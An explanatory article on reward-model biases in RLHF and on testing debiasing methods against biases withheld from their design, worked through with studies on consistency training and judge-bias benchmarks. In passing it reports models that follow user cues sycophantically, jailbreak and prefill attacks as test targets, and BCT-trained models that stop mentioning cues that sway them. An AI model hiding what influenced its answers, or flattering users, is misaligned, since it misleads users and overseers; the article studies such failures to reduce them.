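# Testing reward model debiasing on biases withheld from the method

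## Reward models, their biases and what it means to hold a bias out

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good the response is. Developers train it on comparisons of responses made by people or other AI systems, then use its scores to train a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because most people can pick the better of two answers to an open question, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one.

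RLHF is now one part of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the other main parts as training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Reward models are used where no such check exists, for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify. These qualities are easy to fake, since a response can be long without being thorough, or confident without being right. If a reward model gives high scores for length or confidence alone, the assistant trained with it will learn to produce them.

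### Training on preference pairs

The training data consist of prompts, each with a chosen response and a rejected one. Developers usually start from an existing language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a score, $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depend only on the difference between their scores:

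$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose two responses score 2.0 and 1.0. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a judge would pick the first response 73 times in 100. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. The loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31, if the judge picked the first response, and $-\ln 0.27$, or 1.31, if the judge picked the second. In the second case, the update pushes the two scores towards each other, and repeated updates can reverse their order.

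Adding 5 to every score changes none of these probabilities, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. A gap of 1 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1.

The label records which response won but not why, so a reward model can lower its loss by using any feature that helps predict the winner, whether or not that feature had anything to do with the judge's reasons.

### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

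The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. It does not change the language model. In one of Lambert's examples, four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the procedure keeps the first.

Reinforcement learning does change the language model, which in this setting takes the name of policy and the symbol $\pi$. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Left alone, this process tends to run off into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

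$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses that the new policy generates. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy produces more text that the reference policy would rarely have produced. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

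Lambert derives the exact solution to this objective, a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the reference policy is equally likely to write two responses whose scores differ by $d$, the optimal policy is $e^{d/\beta}$ times as likely to write the higher-scoring one. With $\beta = 0.1$, a score difference of 0.35 makes that response about 33 times as likely as the other. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so this factor indicates the pressure on the policy rather than forecasting the result. Still, a bias that looks negligible in the scores can noticeably change what the policy writes.

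### Biases and spurious features

A spurious feature correlates with preferred responses in the data but is not a reason for the preference. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) divides the attributes of an answer into causal ones, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. The true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes. If someone repeated the labelling with different annotators and answers, the link between causal attributes and reward would hold, but the links between spurious attributes and reward might change or disappear. The paper also assumes that spurious attributes far outnumber causal ones and that nobody has a complete list of the spurious ones.

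A bias in a reward model is a consistent preference for a feature that does not make responses better. A modest imbalance in the training data is enough to start one. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) counted features in 2,500 preference pairs from a dataset used to train several popular reward models. When only one response in a pair used list-style formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model using only this feature would fit those choices best by giving responses with lists an extra 0.64 points, the natural logarithm of 65.5/34.5.

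Some of that 0.64 may be justified, since readers often find a list easier to use. Only the part that doesn't reflect a benefit to readers is bias, and the preference data cannot separate the two parts.

### Measuring a bias with counterfactual pairs

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains that comparing the average scores of responses with and without a feature can give a misleading measure of bias, because the two groups may also differ in other ways. For example, if the responses with negative sentiment happen to contain more typos than those with positive sentiment, the comparison measures the effects of sentiment and typos together. It can then show a large effect of sentiment in a reward model whose scores don't depend on sentiment at all.

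A counterfactual pair avoids the problem. It consists of two responses to the same prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, in one feature only. The size of the bias is the mean score difference over many such pairs:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[r\big(x_i,\, y_i^{\text{with}}\big) - r\big(x_i,\, y_i^{\text{without}}\big)\Big]$$

In this invented example, the feature is an opening compliment ("What a great question!"), and the rest of each answer stays the same.

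| Prompt | Score without compliment | Score with compliment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long do boiled eggs keep? | 1.2 | 1.7 | +0.5 |
| What causes the tides? | 2.0 | 2.3 | +0.3 |
| How many kilometres are in five miles? | 0.8 | 1.5 | +0.7 |
| Who painted *Guernica*? | 1.6 | 1.5 | −0.1 |

The mean difference is 1.4 divided by 4, or 0.35. Under the Bradley-Terry model, when two answers are equally good and one includes a compliment, the flattering answer wins about 59% of the time instead of 50%.

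So far this shows only that the reward model gives higher scores to answers with compliments. To call that a bias, one must also show that compliments don't improve the answers. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, have a strong language model judge the same pairs. They count a feature as a bias when it raises the reward model's score on average and the judge picks the version without it more often than not. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead collected three human judgements per pair and took the majority. They assess a reward model by whether it agrees with those people, which doesn't always mean ignoring the feature. If readers prefer the longer version of an answer 40% of the time, a reward model that never scores the longer version higher is also wrong.

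Researchers usually make the pairs by asking a language model to rewrite a response so as to add or remove the feature, but the model rarely changes only that feature. It also fixes typos and smooths the grammar. Reber and colleagues deal with this by rewriting twice. They have the model add the feature, then remove it from its own rewrite, and they compare the two rewrites without using the original. The incidental improvements appear in both rewrites, so their effects on the score cancel. The cancellation is exact only if the side effects are the same in both directions and their effect on the score adds to that of the feature without interacting with it. Wang and colleagues instead use rewriters from three different companies, reasoning that a bias that appears with all three is unlikely to come from the way any one of them rewrites text.

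The result also depends on the prompts. A reward model might favour lists in how-to guides and nowhere else. Every bias figure is therefore specific to an audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and responses used to check the reward model.

### Biases with names and biases without

Many debiasing methods target a bias that their designers can name. The clearest example is a length correction, which estimates how the score changes with response length and removes that trend. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates the trend by locally weighted regression, which makes a separate small fit around each length.

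Other methods work for many features, but someone has to specify the feature first. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort responses into bins by the suspect feature and penalise the reward model during training when the distribution of its scores differs between bins. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) requires a label for the feature, such as "longer" or "shorter". Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, build a separate probe for each bias. The probe is a direction in the network's internal activations that separates two kinds of answer, such as wordy and concise ones. They remove that direction before the network computes the score.

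Some more ambitious methods are said to work without anyone naming the bias. Srivastava and colleagues say that their method, Crome, builds its training examples "without any knowledge of spurious factors". A language model lists what makes an answer good and writes versions that are better or worse in just those respects, and the reward model learns to rank them. The reward model also learns to score two answers as a tie when both are paired with an unrelated question that neither helps to answer. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats text as the product of hidden spurious and non-spurious factors, and shows that the non-spurious ones can be recovered from data with or without a proxy for the spurious ones.

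A developer would want a debiasing method to work on biases it was not designed for, because no designer would think to list some of them in advance. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company traced the habit largely to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that signal scored outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs to the same problem without either word. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", and the habit spread to responses that did not use the personality.

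The two kinds of claim need different tests. To show that a correction reduces length bias, developers can measure that bias before and after the correction on fresh prompts. The correction can succeed even if sycophancy (a preference for responses that agree with or flatter the user) stays the same. A careful developer would want to know if it made sycophancy worse, but that would be a side effect. A claim that a method protects against biases nobody has named has to be tested on biases that played no part in making the method. Success on the biases its designers listed is no evidence for this claim, because a method that suppressed only those biases would succeed just as well.

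### Withheld from what?

"Played no part" can mean several things, and papers do not always say which they intend.

A bias counts as absent from the training data if nobody built or labelled examples to counteract it. The feature that triggers the bias still occurs there, since ordinary preference data contain responses of every length and tone, and the biases came from such data. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) applies this distinction to language models that grade responses. Its critic's training covered position, verbosity, bandwagon and sentiment biases, and the paper tests the critic on authority, confidence and formatting biases.

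A bias can also be held out from the choice of a method's settings, such as the weight of a penalty, the number of training steps, and which version the researchers keep. Suppose a team trains only on length but tries five penalty weights and keeps the one that gives the lowest compliment bias. The team didn't train on compliments, but it used them to select the result. This is called model selection leakage, and it makes the reported gain too high.

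The hardest way to hold a bias out is to keep it from the designer's knowledge. Anyone who works on reward models has read about length, formatting and sycophancy, and will find it hard not to favour designs that ought to handle them. Srivastava and colleagues name length and formatting as typical spurious attributes in their opening paragraphs, so Crome's designers knew about those features, even though its training examples make no direct use of them. The language models that researchers use as tools were trained on the same literature. When Wang and colleagues prompt a language model to suggest candidate reward model biases, they leave out what the candidates are for, to avoid steering it towards biases already described in its training text. Experimenters can get closer to real ignorance by planting artificial spurious features themselves, or by searching for new biases after the method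 is final.

In practice, a bias can meet one of these conditions and fail another. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a system that generates explanations of a reward model's preferences and picks out those that seem unrelated to quality. It then writes the suspect features into rejected responses and fine-tunes the reward model on the result. The designers need not have anticipated any of these biases, but the fine-tuning data are full of them. A good score on those biases would show that the system can find and repair biases, but not how the repaired model handles one that the search missed.

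An ordinary held-out set satisfies none of the three conditions. In most of machine learning, holding data out means keeping back some examples of the task. For a length correction, those would be new prompts with new pairs of long and short answers, but the designers already had length bias in mind, trained against it and used it to adjust their settings. Such a test detects overfitting, which Lambert characterises as a gap between two samples of the same task. It is useful because it shows whether the method learned something about length in general or only about the training examples. A test described as "out-of-distribution" may not satisfy the conditions either. Fein and colleagues use the phrase for new data on which they check the same biases that their probes were built to remove.

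### Tuned biases, held-out biases and the transfer ratio

A bias is tuned if it influenced a method's training data, design or choice of settings, and held out if it was used only for the final test. Any one of those three influences is enough, so the compliment bias in the penalty-weight example counts as tuned even though no compliment appeared in the training pairs.

The transfer ratio compares what a method achieves on each kind:

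$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{\text{improvement on held-out biases}}{\text{improvement on tuned biases}}$$

Suppose a method tuned on length bias reduces that bias from 0.80 to 0.20, an improvement of 0.60. A held-out compliment bias falls from 0.35 to 0.26, an improvement of 0.09. The ratio of the held-out improvement to the tuned one is 0.15. A ratio of 1 would mean that the method reduces held-out biases as much as tuned ones, and a ratio of 0 would mean that it leaves held-out biases unchanged. If the compliment bias had instead risen to 0.41, the ratio would have been −0.10.

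The ratio depends on how improvement is defined. If it means the share of the bias removed, the same invented results give 75% for length, 26% for compliments, and a ratio of 0.34. Either definition is acceptable, but two methods are comparable only if both use the same one. When the improvement on tuned biases is close to zero, the ratio is unstable and is best left out. An average over several held-out biases can hide one that got worse. A method with no tuned biases has no denominator for the ratio, so its improvement on held-out biases has to be reported alone.

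A ratio from one held-out bias also depends heavily on which bias was held out. A method tuned on length may well reduce repetition bias too, because repetitive answers are long. The leave-one-bias-out protocol addresses this by withholding each family of biases in turn, where a family is a group that researchers expect to share a mechanism.

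## Training on one bias and testing on eight others

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained a language model against one bias and then measured eight others that were absent from the training data. They studied the model's answers to multiple-choice questions and did not train or test a reward model. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the figures are a poor guide to how biased current systems are. The experiment is still useful because it measured the same model on both the bias it was trained against and the held-out ones, so a transfer ratio can be calculated.

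### Bias-augmented consistency training

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to reason step by step before it answers, but that reasoning can be misleading. If a user remarks that the answer is probably B, the model may switch to B and argue for it without mentioning the remark. Chua and colleagues call this biased reasoning. They treat it as an inconsistency because the model reasons differently about the same question when the remark is missing.

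Their training method, BCT for short, has three steps:

1. Ask the model a plain question and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a cue to the question that points to a randomly chosen option.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response when it sees the question with the cue.

Training doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. The cue sometimes points to the correct option so that the model learns to ignore the cue. If the cue were always wrong, the model could instead learn to avoid whatever the user suggests.

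The only cue in training was Suggested Answer, in which the user says which option seems right. GPT-4 wrote 64 paraphrases of it, and the researchers also varied its place in the prompt and added a negated version ("I don't think the answer is..."). They trained on 10,000 examples with this cue, half with step-by-step reasoning and half with only an answer, plus 10,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. They ran the fine-tuning eight times and averaged the results.

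Fine-tuning a model on its own responses might change its biases even without cues. The researchers therefore trained a self-training control on the same amount of text, with the same kinds of recorded responses but no cues in the prompts. The difference between the control and BCT is the effect of the cues.

### The biased reasoning rate

For most of the biases, the test is a kind of counterfactual pair. The model answers a question with and without a cue towards a wrong option $w$, and the biased reasoning rate (BRR) is the difference:

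$$\text{BRR} = P(\text{answer } w \mid \text{question with cue}) - P(\text{answer } w \mid \text{question alone})$$

The original GPT-3.5 chose the wrong option 35.5% of the time when the user suggested it and 12.5% when nobody did, a BRR of 23 points. After BCT, it chose the suggested option 15.6% of the time, which leaves a BRR of about 3 points. The BRR ratio divides the BRR after training by the BRR before, so 0 means the bias is gone and 1 means it is unchanged.

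The biases Are You Sure? and Positional Bias don't favour a particular wrong option, so their rate is instead how often the model changes its answer when it should not. Most of the tests used 600 questions, 150 from each of four datasets that were absent from training, so they also tested the held-out biases on new tasks.

| Bias | What influences the model | Original BRR | Control BRR | BCT BRR | BCT ratio |
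|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested Answer (trained) | The user suggests an option | 23 | 16 | 3 | .14 |
| Are You Sure? | The user questions a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 | .34 |
| Post Hoc | The chat history shows the model giving a wrong answer | 33 | 32 | 25 | .74 |
| Wrong Few-Shot | An earlier example gives the same question a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 | .29 |
| Argument | The prompt contains an argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 | .89 |
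| Squares | Black squares mark correct options in the examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 | .41 |
| Hindsight | Examples in which a bet's outcome always matches its odds, then one in which it doesn't | 34 | 33 | 25 | .73 |
| Distractor Fact | An irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 14 | 12 | 6 | .42 |
| Positional Bias | The order of two responses under comparison | 51 | 48 | 49 | .95 |
| Held-out average | | 43 | 38 | 27 | .63 |

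(An appendix table in the paper has the Argument and Distractor Fact rows the other way round. The accuracy figures support the version above: the original model got only 13.5% of questions right under Argument, against 51.2% under Distractor Fact.)

### How much of the improvement transferred

BCT reduced the trained bias by 86% and the held-out biases by an average of 37%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a transfer ratio of 0.43.

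Training without cues, the control, removed 28% of the Suggested Answer bias and 12% of the held-out average. Subtracting these reductions leaves 58% and 25%. The ratio is still 0.43 because ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about a third of the improvement in both cases.

The result is very different when improvement is measured in percentage points. The trained bias fell by 20 points and the held-out average by 16, a ratio of 0.80. The held-out biases started nearly twice as large, so removing a smaller share of them lowered them by almost as many points. The share removed is better for estimating how much of an unknown bias would survive, but a paper that reported only the ratio in points could make the same results look almost like full transfer.

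Much of the transfer came from the variety of the training cues. When a single wording of Suggested Answer replaced the paraphrases, the held-out ratio was .80, so BCT reduced held-out bias by only 20%. The number of BCT examples mattered less, since a run with 2,000 of them among 100,000 total examples still reached a ratio of .66.

The training also had an unwanted effect on tasks that require a model to follow an instruction that looks like a mistake, such as copying a text with its errors intact. Accuracy on these tasks fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, compared with 49.5% for the control. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to disregard users too broadly.

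Learning to ignore a user's suggestion did not make the model less sensitive to how a question was worded. The researchers rewrote each question in ten ways and measured how much the answers varied, using entropy, which is zero when all ten answers agree. Entropy was 1.01 bits for the original model and 1.10 for both BCT and the control.

### Argument and Positional Bias

Chua and colleagues single out two biases, Argument and Positional Bias, as failures of generalisation. They suggest that Argument is different because the model copies flawed reasoning steps from the prompt, whereas most of the other cues anchor the model to an option. For Positional Bias, they point out that the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to learn to ignore. They did not test either hypothesis.

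BCT's result on Argument looks less like a failure when measured in points. Argument fell by 8 points, from 67 to 59, and Distractor Fact also fell by 8, from 14 to 6. Their ratios (.89 and .42) differ because Argument started out almost five times as large. The control made Argument worse, so compared with the control, BCT reduced it by 13 points, more than twice the reduction for Distractor Fact on the same comparison.

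Positional Bias barely changed, from 51 to 49, and the control did slightly better than BCT. Positional Bias is the only one of the nine tests in which the model judges the quality of responses, the task closest to a reward model's.

If the explanation for Positional Bias is right, training on one bias may not generalize well to the biases of reward models. Two options always come in some order, and a response always has some length and tone. None of these is a separate piece of text that a model could learn to skip. Chua and colleagues also acknowledge that BCT needs a version of the prompt without the bias, and no such version exists for the order of options. For length or tone, researchers have to create the comparison by rewriting responses, which has side effects.

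The results also don't follow any obvious order of similarity to Suggested Answer. The researchers thought Post Hoc and Wrong Few-Shot were perhaps the most similar to it, since both contain text that presents an option as correct, but the ratio was .74 for Post Hoc and .29 for Wrong Few-Shot.

### Leave-one-bias-out, step by step

All eight results come from training on Suggested Answer. The appendices vary the response format and the mix of training data, but never the training bias. Training on each of the nine biases alone would give 72 results on held-out biases, of which the published table contains eight. Those eight are not enough to tell whether Suggested Answer is an unusually good or poor bias to train on.

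Leave-one-bias-out rotates the withheld bias. For $K$ families of biases in a reward model, it works as follows:

1. Before any training, fix the list of families, the measure for each one and the audit distribution. The families must be distinct enough that withholding one doesn't leave a near-copy in the training data.
2. Measure all $K$ families in the original reward model, $M_0$.
3. Withhold family $k$. Debias a fresh copy of $M_0$ using the other $K-1$ families, and choose every setting on those families alone. Call the result $M_{-k}$.
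4. Train a control in the same way but without the debiasing signal.
5. Measure family $k$ in $M_{-k}$ and in the control.
6. Go back to $M_0$ and repeat with the next family, until each has been withheld once.

Each round is called a fold. Its main result is the share of the withheld bias that remains:

$$R_k = \frac{|B_k(M_{-k})|}{|B_k(M_0)|}$$

Here $B_k$ is the size of the bias, for example the mean score difference over counterfactual pairs. The absolute values matter because debiasing can overshoot and turn a preference for long answers into a preference for short ones. A transfer ratio is $1-R_k$ divided by the average share of bias removed from the $K-1$ families used in that fold.

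Chua and colleagues trained on one bias and tested on eight others, whereas leave-one-bias-out trains on every bias family except one. That is closer to the position of a developer who has dealt with every known bias and is wondering about the next one. More varied training might transfer better, as the paraphrase result suggests, so 37% may be too low an estimate for that developer. It may also be too high, if Suggested Answer happened to be a good choice of training bias.

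The number of runs required is probably one reason to choose a less thorough test. With nine bias families and eight repeats of each run, leave-one-bias-out takes 72 debiasing runs and 72 control runs, while the published design took eight of each.

A report should give the result of every fold. If four folds leave .40, .55, .60 and 1.15 of the withheld bias, the mean is .68, a reduction of about a third, even though the method made the last bias 15% larger. A developer who doesn't know what the next bias will be has no reason to expect an average one, so the report should list the worst fold separately. It should also give the number of folds, since the worst of twenty results tends to be more extreme than the worst of four.

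### Uncertainty over biases

An average over held-out biases is uncertain because it depends on which questions and which biases the test includes. Adding questions reduces the uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of biases, which matters more for a claim about biases that nobody has named.

The table allows a rough calculation. The eight held-out ratios have a mean of .60, slightly below the published .63, which comes from averaging the rates before dividing. Their standard deviation is .26. Treating the eight biases as a random sample, the 95% interval for the mean is

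$$0.60 \pm 2.36 \times \frac{0.26}{\sqrt{8}} \approx 0.38 \text{ to } 0.81$$

where 2.36 is the multiplier from the $t$ distribution for a sample of eight. The average share removed could therefore be anywhere from about 19% to 62%. Dividing by the 86% for the trained bias gives a transfer ratio between roughly 0.2 and 0.7.

The error margins Chua and colleagues report for the average rates imply that the ratio's interval over questions is about .57 to .68, assuming the errors before and after training are independent. The interval over biases is about four times as wide.

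Even that interval is for an average over many biases. For a single new bias, the corresponding range is about −.06 to 1.25, so the data are compatible with that bias disappearing completely or growing by a quarter.

These figures are still too optimistic in some respects. The eight biases are not a random sample, since the researchers left out several cues that didn't influence GPT-3.5 enough to measure. Squares and Hindsight both rely on misleading patterns in examples, so the sample may contain fewer than eight independent cases. The calculation also treats the training bias as fixed, and only repeating the experiment with different training biases could show how much the results depend on that choice.

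### Later consistency training

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, add part of a second row. They trained two models with downloadable weights, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, on an argument for a wrong option and tested them on five other cues from the same suite. The training cue is close to the Argument bias, which had barely improved in relative terms in 2024.

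BCT significantly reduced the trained bias in both models. The average over the held-out biases fell in Llama but did not improve significantly in GPT-OSS, mainly because Post Hoc became significantly worse. Post Hoc was the only test cue spread over several conversation turns. It was also the only bias the researchers say they left out of the evaluations used to choose settings. The other four may have influenced those settings, which would make Post Hoc the most strictly held-out bias of the five.

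The same paper introduces an alternative, rate matching. Suppose a model picks the cued option in 40% of its responses with the cue and in 5% without it. Reinforcement learning then rewards responses that bring the 40% closer to 5%, without constraining the wording of the reasoning. Rate matching reduced the trained bias less than BCT did in both models. Averaged over the held-out biases, it did as well as BCT in Llama and better in GPT-OSS. For GPT-OSS, choosing the method that most reduced the trained bias would therefore have meant choosing the one that did worse on the held-out biases.

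As a side effect, models trained with BCT mentioned a cue less often when it changed their answer, both for the trained bias and, on average, for the held-out biases. Imran and colleagues attribute this to the training target, which is a response to a prompt without the cue, so training penalises any mention of it. The bias that remains after BCT can therefore be harder to detect, even though the bias rate is lower.

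*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared BCT with a variant that trains the model to keep its internal activations consistent. BCT defended better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. The activation method had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also tests transfer between quite different problems in one model, Gemma 3 27B. Besides sycophancy and jailbreaks, it measures frustration (distressed-sounding text after repeated rejection by the user) and prefill attacks (where an attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply). The sycophancy column is a BRR ratio, and lower is better in every column.

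| Trained on | Sycophancy | Jailbreak success | Frustration (0–10) | Extra compliance under prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | .49 | 4.50 | .52 |
| Sycophancy (matching activations in the MLP layers) | .04 | .47 | 5.91 | .34 |
| Jailbreaks (BCT) | .42 | .51 | 0.81 | .34 |
| Frustration (BCT) | .94 | .87 | 0.54 | .40 |

Training against frustration raised the jailbreak success rate from .49 to .87. Gautam and colleagues think the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong reaction to a harmful request. They think training on one problem helps with another when both need the same correction, and makes it worse when they need opposite corrections. Training on jailbreaks did not reduce their success rate in this model, but it removed 58% of the sycophancy. A transfer ratio for the jailbreak row would be meaningless because the improvement on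 jailbreaks was slightly below zero.

The table is only a partial rotation, covering three training problems, two methods and one model. It still shows that the effect on a held-out problem can change sign depending on the training problem, which a single row could not show.

### A bias detector for language model judges

Language models that judge responses are closer to reward models than models that answer quiz questions are. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) built a separate model, a reasoning-based bias detector, to correct such judges. The detector reads a judge's verdict, writes an analysis of whether bias affected it, and returns the analysis so the judge can reconsider. They trained it on about 1,670 examples covering four biases: verbosity, position, bandwagon (a claim that most people prefer one answer) and sentiment.

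Across eight judges, the 8-billion-parameter version raised accuracy by an average of 37.2 points on the verbosity test, 9.9 on bandwagon and 8.5 on sentiment. On the position test, the share of cases judged correctly in both orders rose by 7.2 points.

Yang and colleagues also report "strong generalization across biases and domains", but none of the tests in their main text involves a held-out bias. Their cross-bias test combines verbosity with bandwagon, and both were in the training data. The other tests change the prompt, the subject matter or the benchmark, but still use biases from the original four. They are good evidence that the detector learned more than its training examples.

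One of the researchers' checks shows that testing a detector on the bias it was tuned for can be misleading. In the verbosity data, the correct answer was always the short one, about 2 tokens against 139. A detector trained only on yes-or-no bias labels did well on the ordinary test set, but it had learned to favour short answers. When the researchers built a set in which the longer answer was always correct, the detector's accuracy fell to zero. The version trained on written reasoning stayed accurate.

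*The Judge Can Debias Itself* provides the missing test, because it uses this same detector as its critic without retraining it. The table shows the change in percentage points for three newer judges, compared with ordinary prompting.

| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity (tuned) | +3.8 | +2.2 | +13.0 |
| Bandwagon (tuned) | +1.0 | +3.0 | +2.4 |
| Sentiment (tuned) | +1.2 | +2.0 | +3.4 |
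| Position (tuned) | −5.4 | −3.8 | −23.3 |
| Authority (held out) | +2.4 | +6.4 | +10.8 |
| Confidence (held out) | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Formatting (held out) | −2.6 | −1.2 | −2.6 |

Results got worse in five of the nine held-out cases. The declines are small, between 5 and 13 answers out of 500, and some may be noise, but results on formatting fell for all three judges. The average across the held-out cases rose by 1.2 points, all of it from authority, which improved for all three judges.

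For position bias, this test counts a judge as consistent if it picks the same response in both orders, right or wrong, while Yang and colleagues required it to be right both times. This difference may explain part of the disagreement. With position included, the average gain on tuned biases is about zero, so there is no sensible transfer ratio. Without it, the gain is 3.6 points and the ratio is 0.34. The closeness of this ratio to the 0.43 for BCT means little, because one is calculated from points and the other from shares, and each rests on a handful of biases.

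The consistency experiments changed how language models answer, and the detector corrects the verdicts of judges that write text, so none of these experiments is a leave-one-bias-out study of a reward model. Testing the detector on each of its four biases after training it on the other three would take only four training runs.

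## Deciding when two biases belong to the same family

Leave-one-bias-out testing depends on distinct families of biases, which researchers must define before training starts. If the families are too narrow, the training data will contain near-copies of the withheld bias, but if they are too wide, there will be few families to withhold.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that measures 12 types of bias. It is a good case to work with because it covers reward models as well as judges that write text, it already sorts the types into four groups, and some types within a group look very alike.

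### The 12 types in JudgeBiasBench

The benchmark starts from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people chose between two responses to the same prompt. For each type of bias in the "superficial quality" group, a language model adds the relevant feature to the rejected response and tones it down in the chosen one. For gender and race, a statement such as "I am a woman" goes at the start of the better response. A stronger model then judges each altered pair again, and the researchers discard any pair where it no longer agrees with the original human choice. Two people checked 100 of the remaining rewritten pairs and found the intended feature in 95 and the original order of quality in 97.

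The metric is the bias sensitivity rate (BSR), the share of a judge's correct choices that become wrong once the bias goes in:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{pairs judged correctly before injection and wrongly after}}{\text{pairs judged correctly before injection}}$$

Zhou and colleagues tested seven reward models that output a single score. The means in this table are simple averages of their results.

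| Group | Bias | The judge favours an answer that... | Mean BSR (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superficial quality | Length | is longer | 24.6 | 12.5–38.2 |
| | Authority | cites sources | 7.7 | 3.5–12.4 |
| | Beauty | has attractive formatting | 36.2 | 20.4–50.2 |
| | Assertiveness | sounds certain | 17.6 | 6.3–28.1 |
| | Sycophancy | agrees with or flatters the user | 16.2 | 10.5–20.5 |
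| | Sentiment | has a more emotional tone | 9.8 | 4.7–14.9 |
| | Concreteness | adds specific details and technical terms | 19.0 | 7.8–38.2 |
| Diversity | Gender | leaves out the author's gender | 25.9 | 15.2–35.2 |
| | Race | leaves out the author's race | 31.5 | 18.0–55.0 |
| Context | Bandwagon | most people supposedly prefer | – | – |
| | Superficial reflection | follows a phrase like "wait, let me think" | – | – |
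| Presentation | Position | comes first | – | – |

The last three types need two responses side by side, so they don't apply to a reward model that scores one response at a time.

Accuracy on ordinary pairs does not predict these results well. Two of the reward models were almost equally accurate before injection (83.0% and 83.1%), but their overall BSRs were 11.4% and 23.3%.

BSR counts only choices that change from right to wrong. For the reward model with 83.0% accuracy, 288 choices changed from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, a net loss of 45 out of 3,004. Much of its 11.4% BSR may therefore come from close calls that almost any rewriting would change. The reward model with the highest BSR had 639 changes from right to wrong and 182 from wrong to right, which looks much more like a real preference for the injected features.

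Zhou and colleagues also distinguish biases from plain judging errors. In one of their examples, the question is the square root of 36, and the rejected response explains that it is 7 because 7 times 7 equals 36. A judge that prefers this response has missed a mistake. Earlier benchmarks counted such failures as biases, even though no irrelevant feature leads the judge to the wrong answer. A debiasing method could therefore score well on a test that includes them by making the reward model better at arithmetic. BSR reduces this problem by leaving out pairs that the judge got wrong from the start.

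### Withholding authority while training on assertiveness

Suppose a team withholds authority bias and trains on the other eight bias types that apply to reward models. Zhou and colleagues illustrate authority bias with a wrong answer attributed to the "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy (Vol. 4)", and assertiveness bias with the same wrong answer introduced by "Undoubtedly". Both additions make a false claim sound more trustworthy than it is.

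Two biases can overlap even more in the data than in their definitions. One assertive response in Zhou and colleagues' data gives "undoubtedly 666" as the answer to "2 plus 2 but spooky" and calls the number "universally recognized" for its eerie connotations. That is close to an appeal to authority, so training on examples like it already exposes the model to the withheld bias.

The team can check how much this matters by training a second model without either type. It should fill the gap with more examples of the remaining types, so that the amount of data stays the same. With invented results:

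| Debiasing data | Authority BSR | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | – |
| All types except authority | 5% | 58% |
| All types except authority and assertiveness | 10% | 17% |

Most of the apparent protection against authority bias came from the assertiveness examples. The 58% is therefore a fair estimate for a new bias that resembles one the developer has already dealt with, but 17% is a better guide for one that doesn't. If both models had reached 5%, the resemblance would have been harmless, and the team could have treated authority and assertiveness as separate families.

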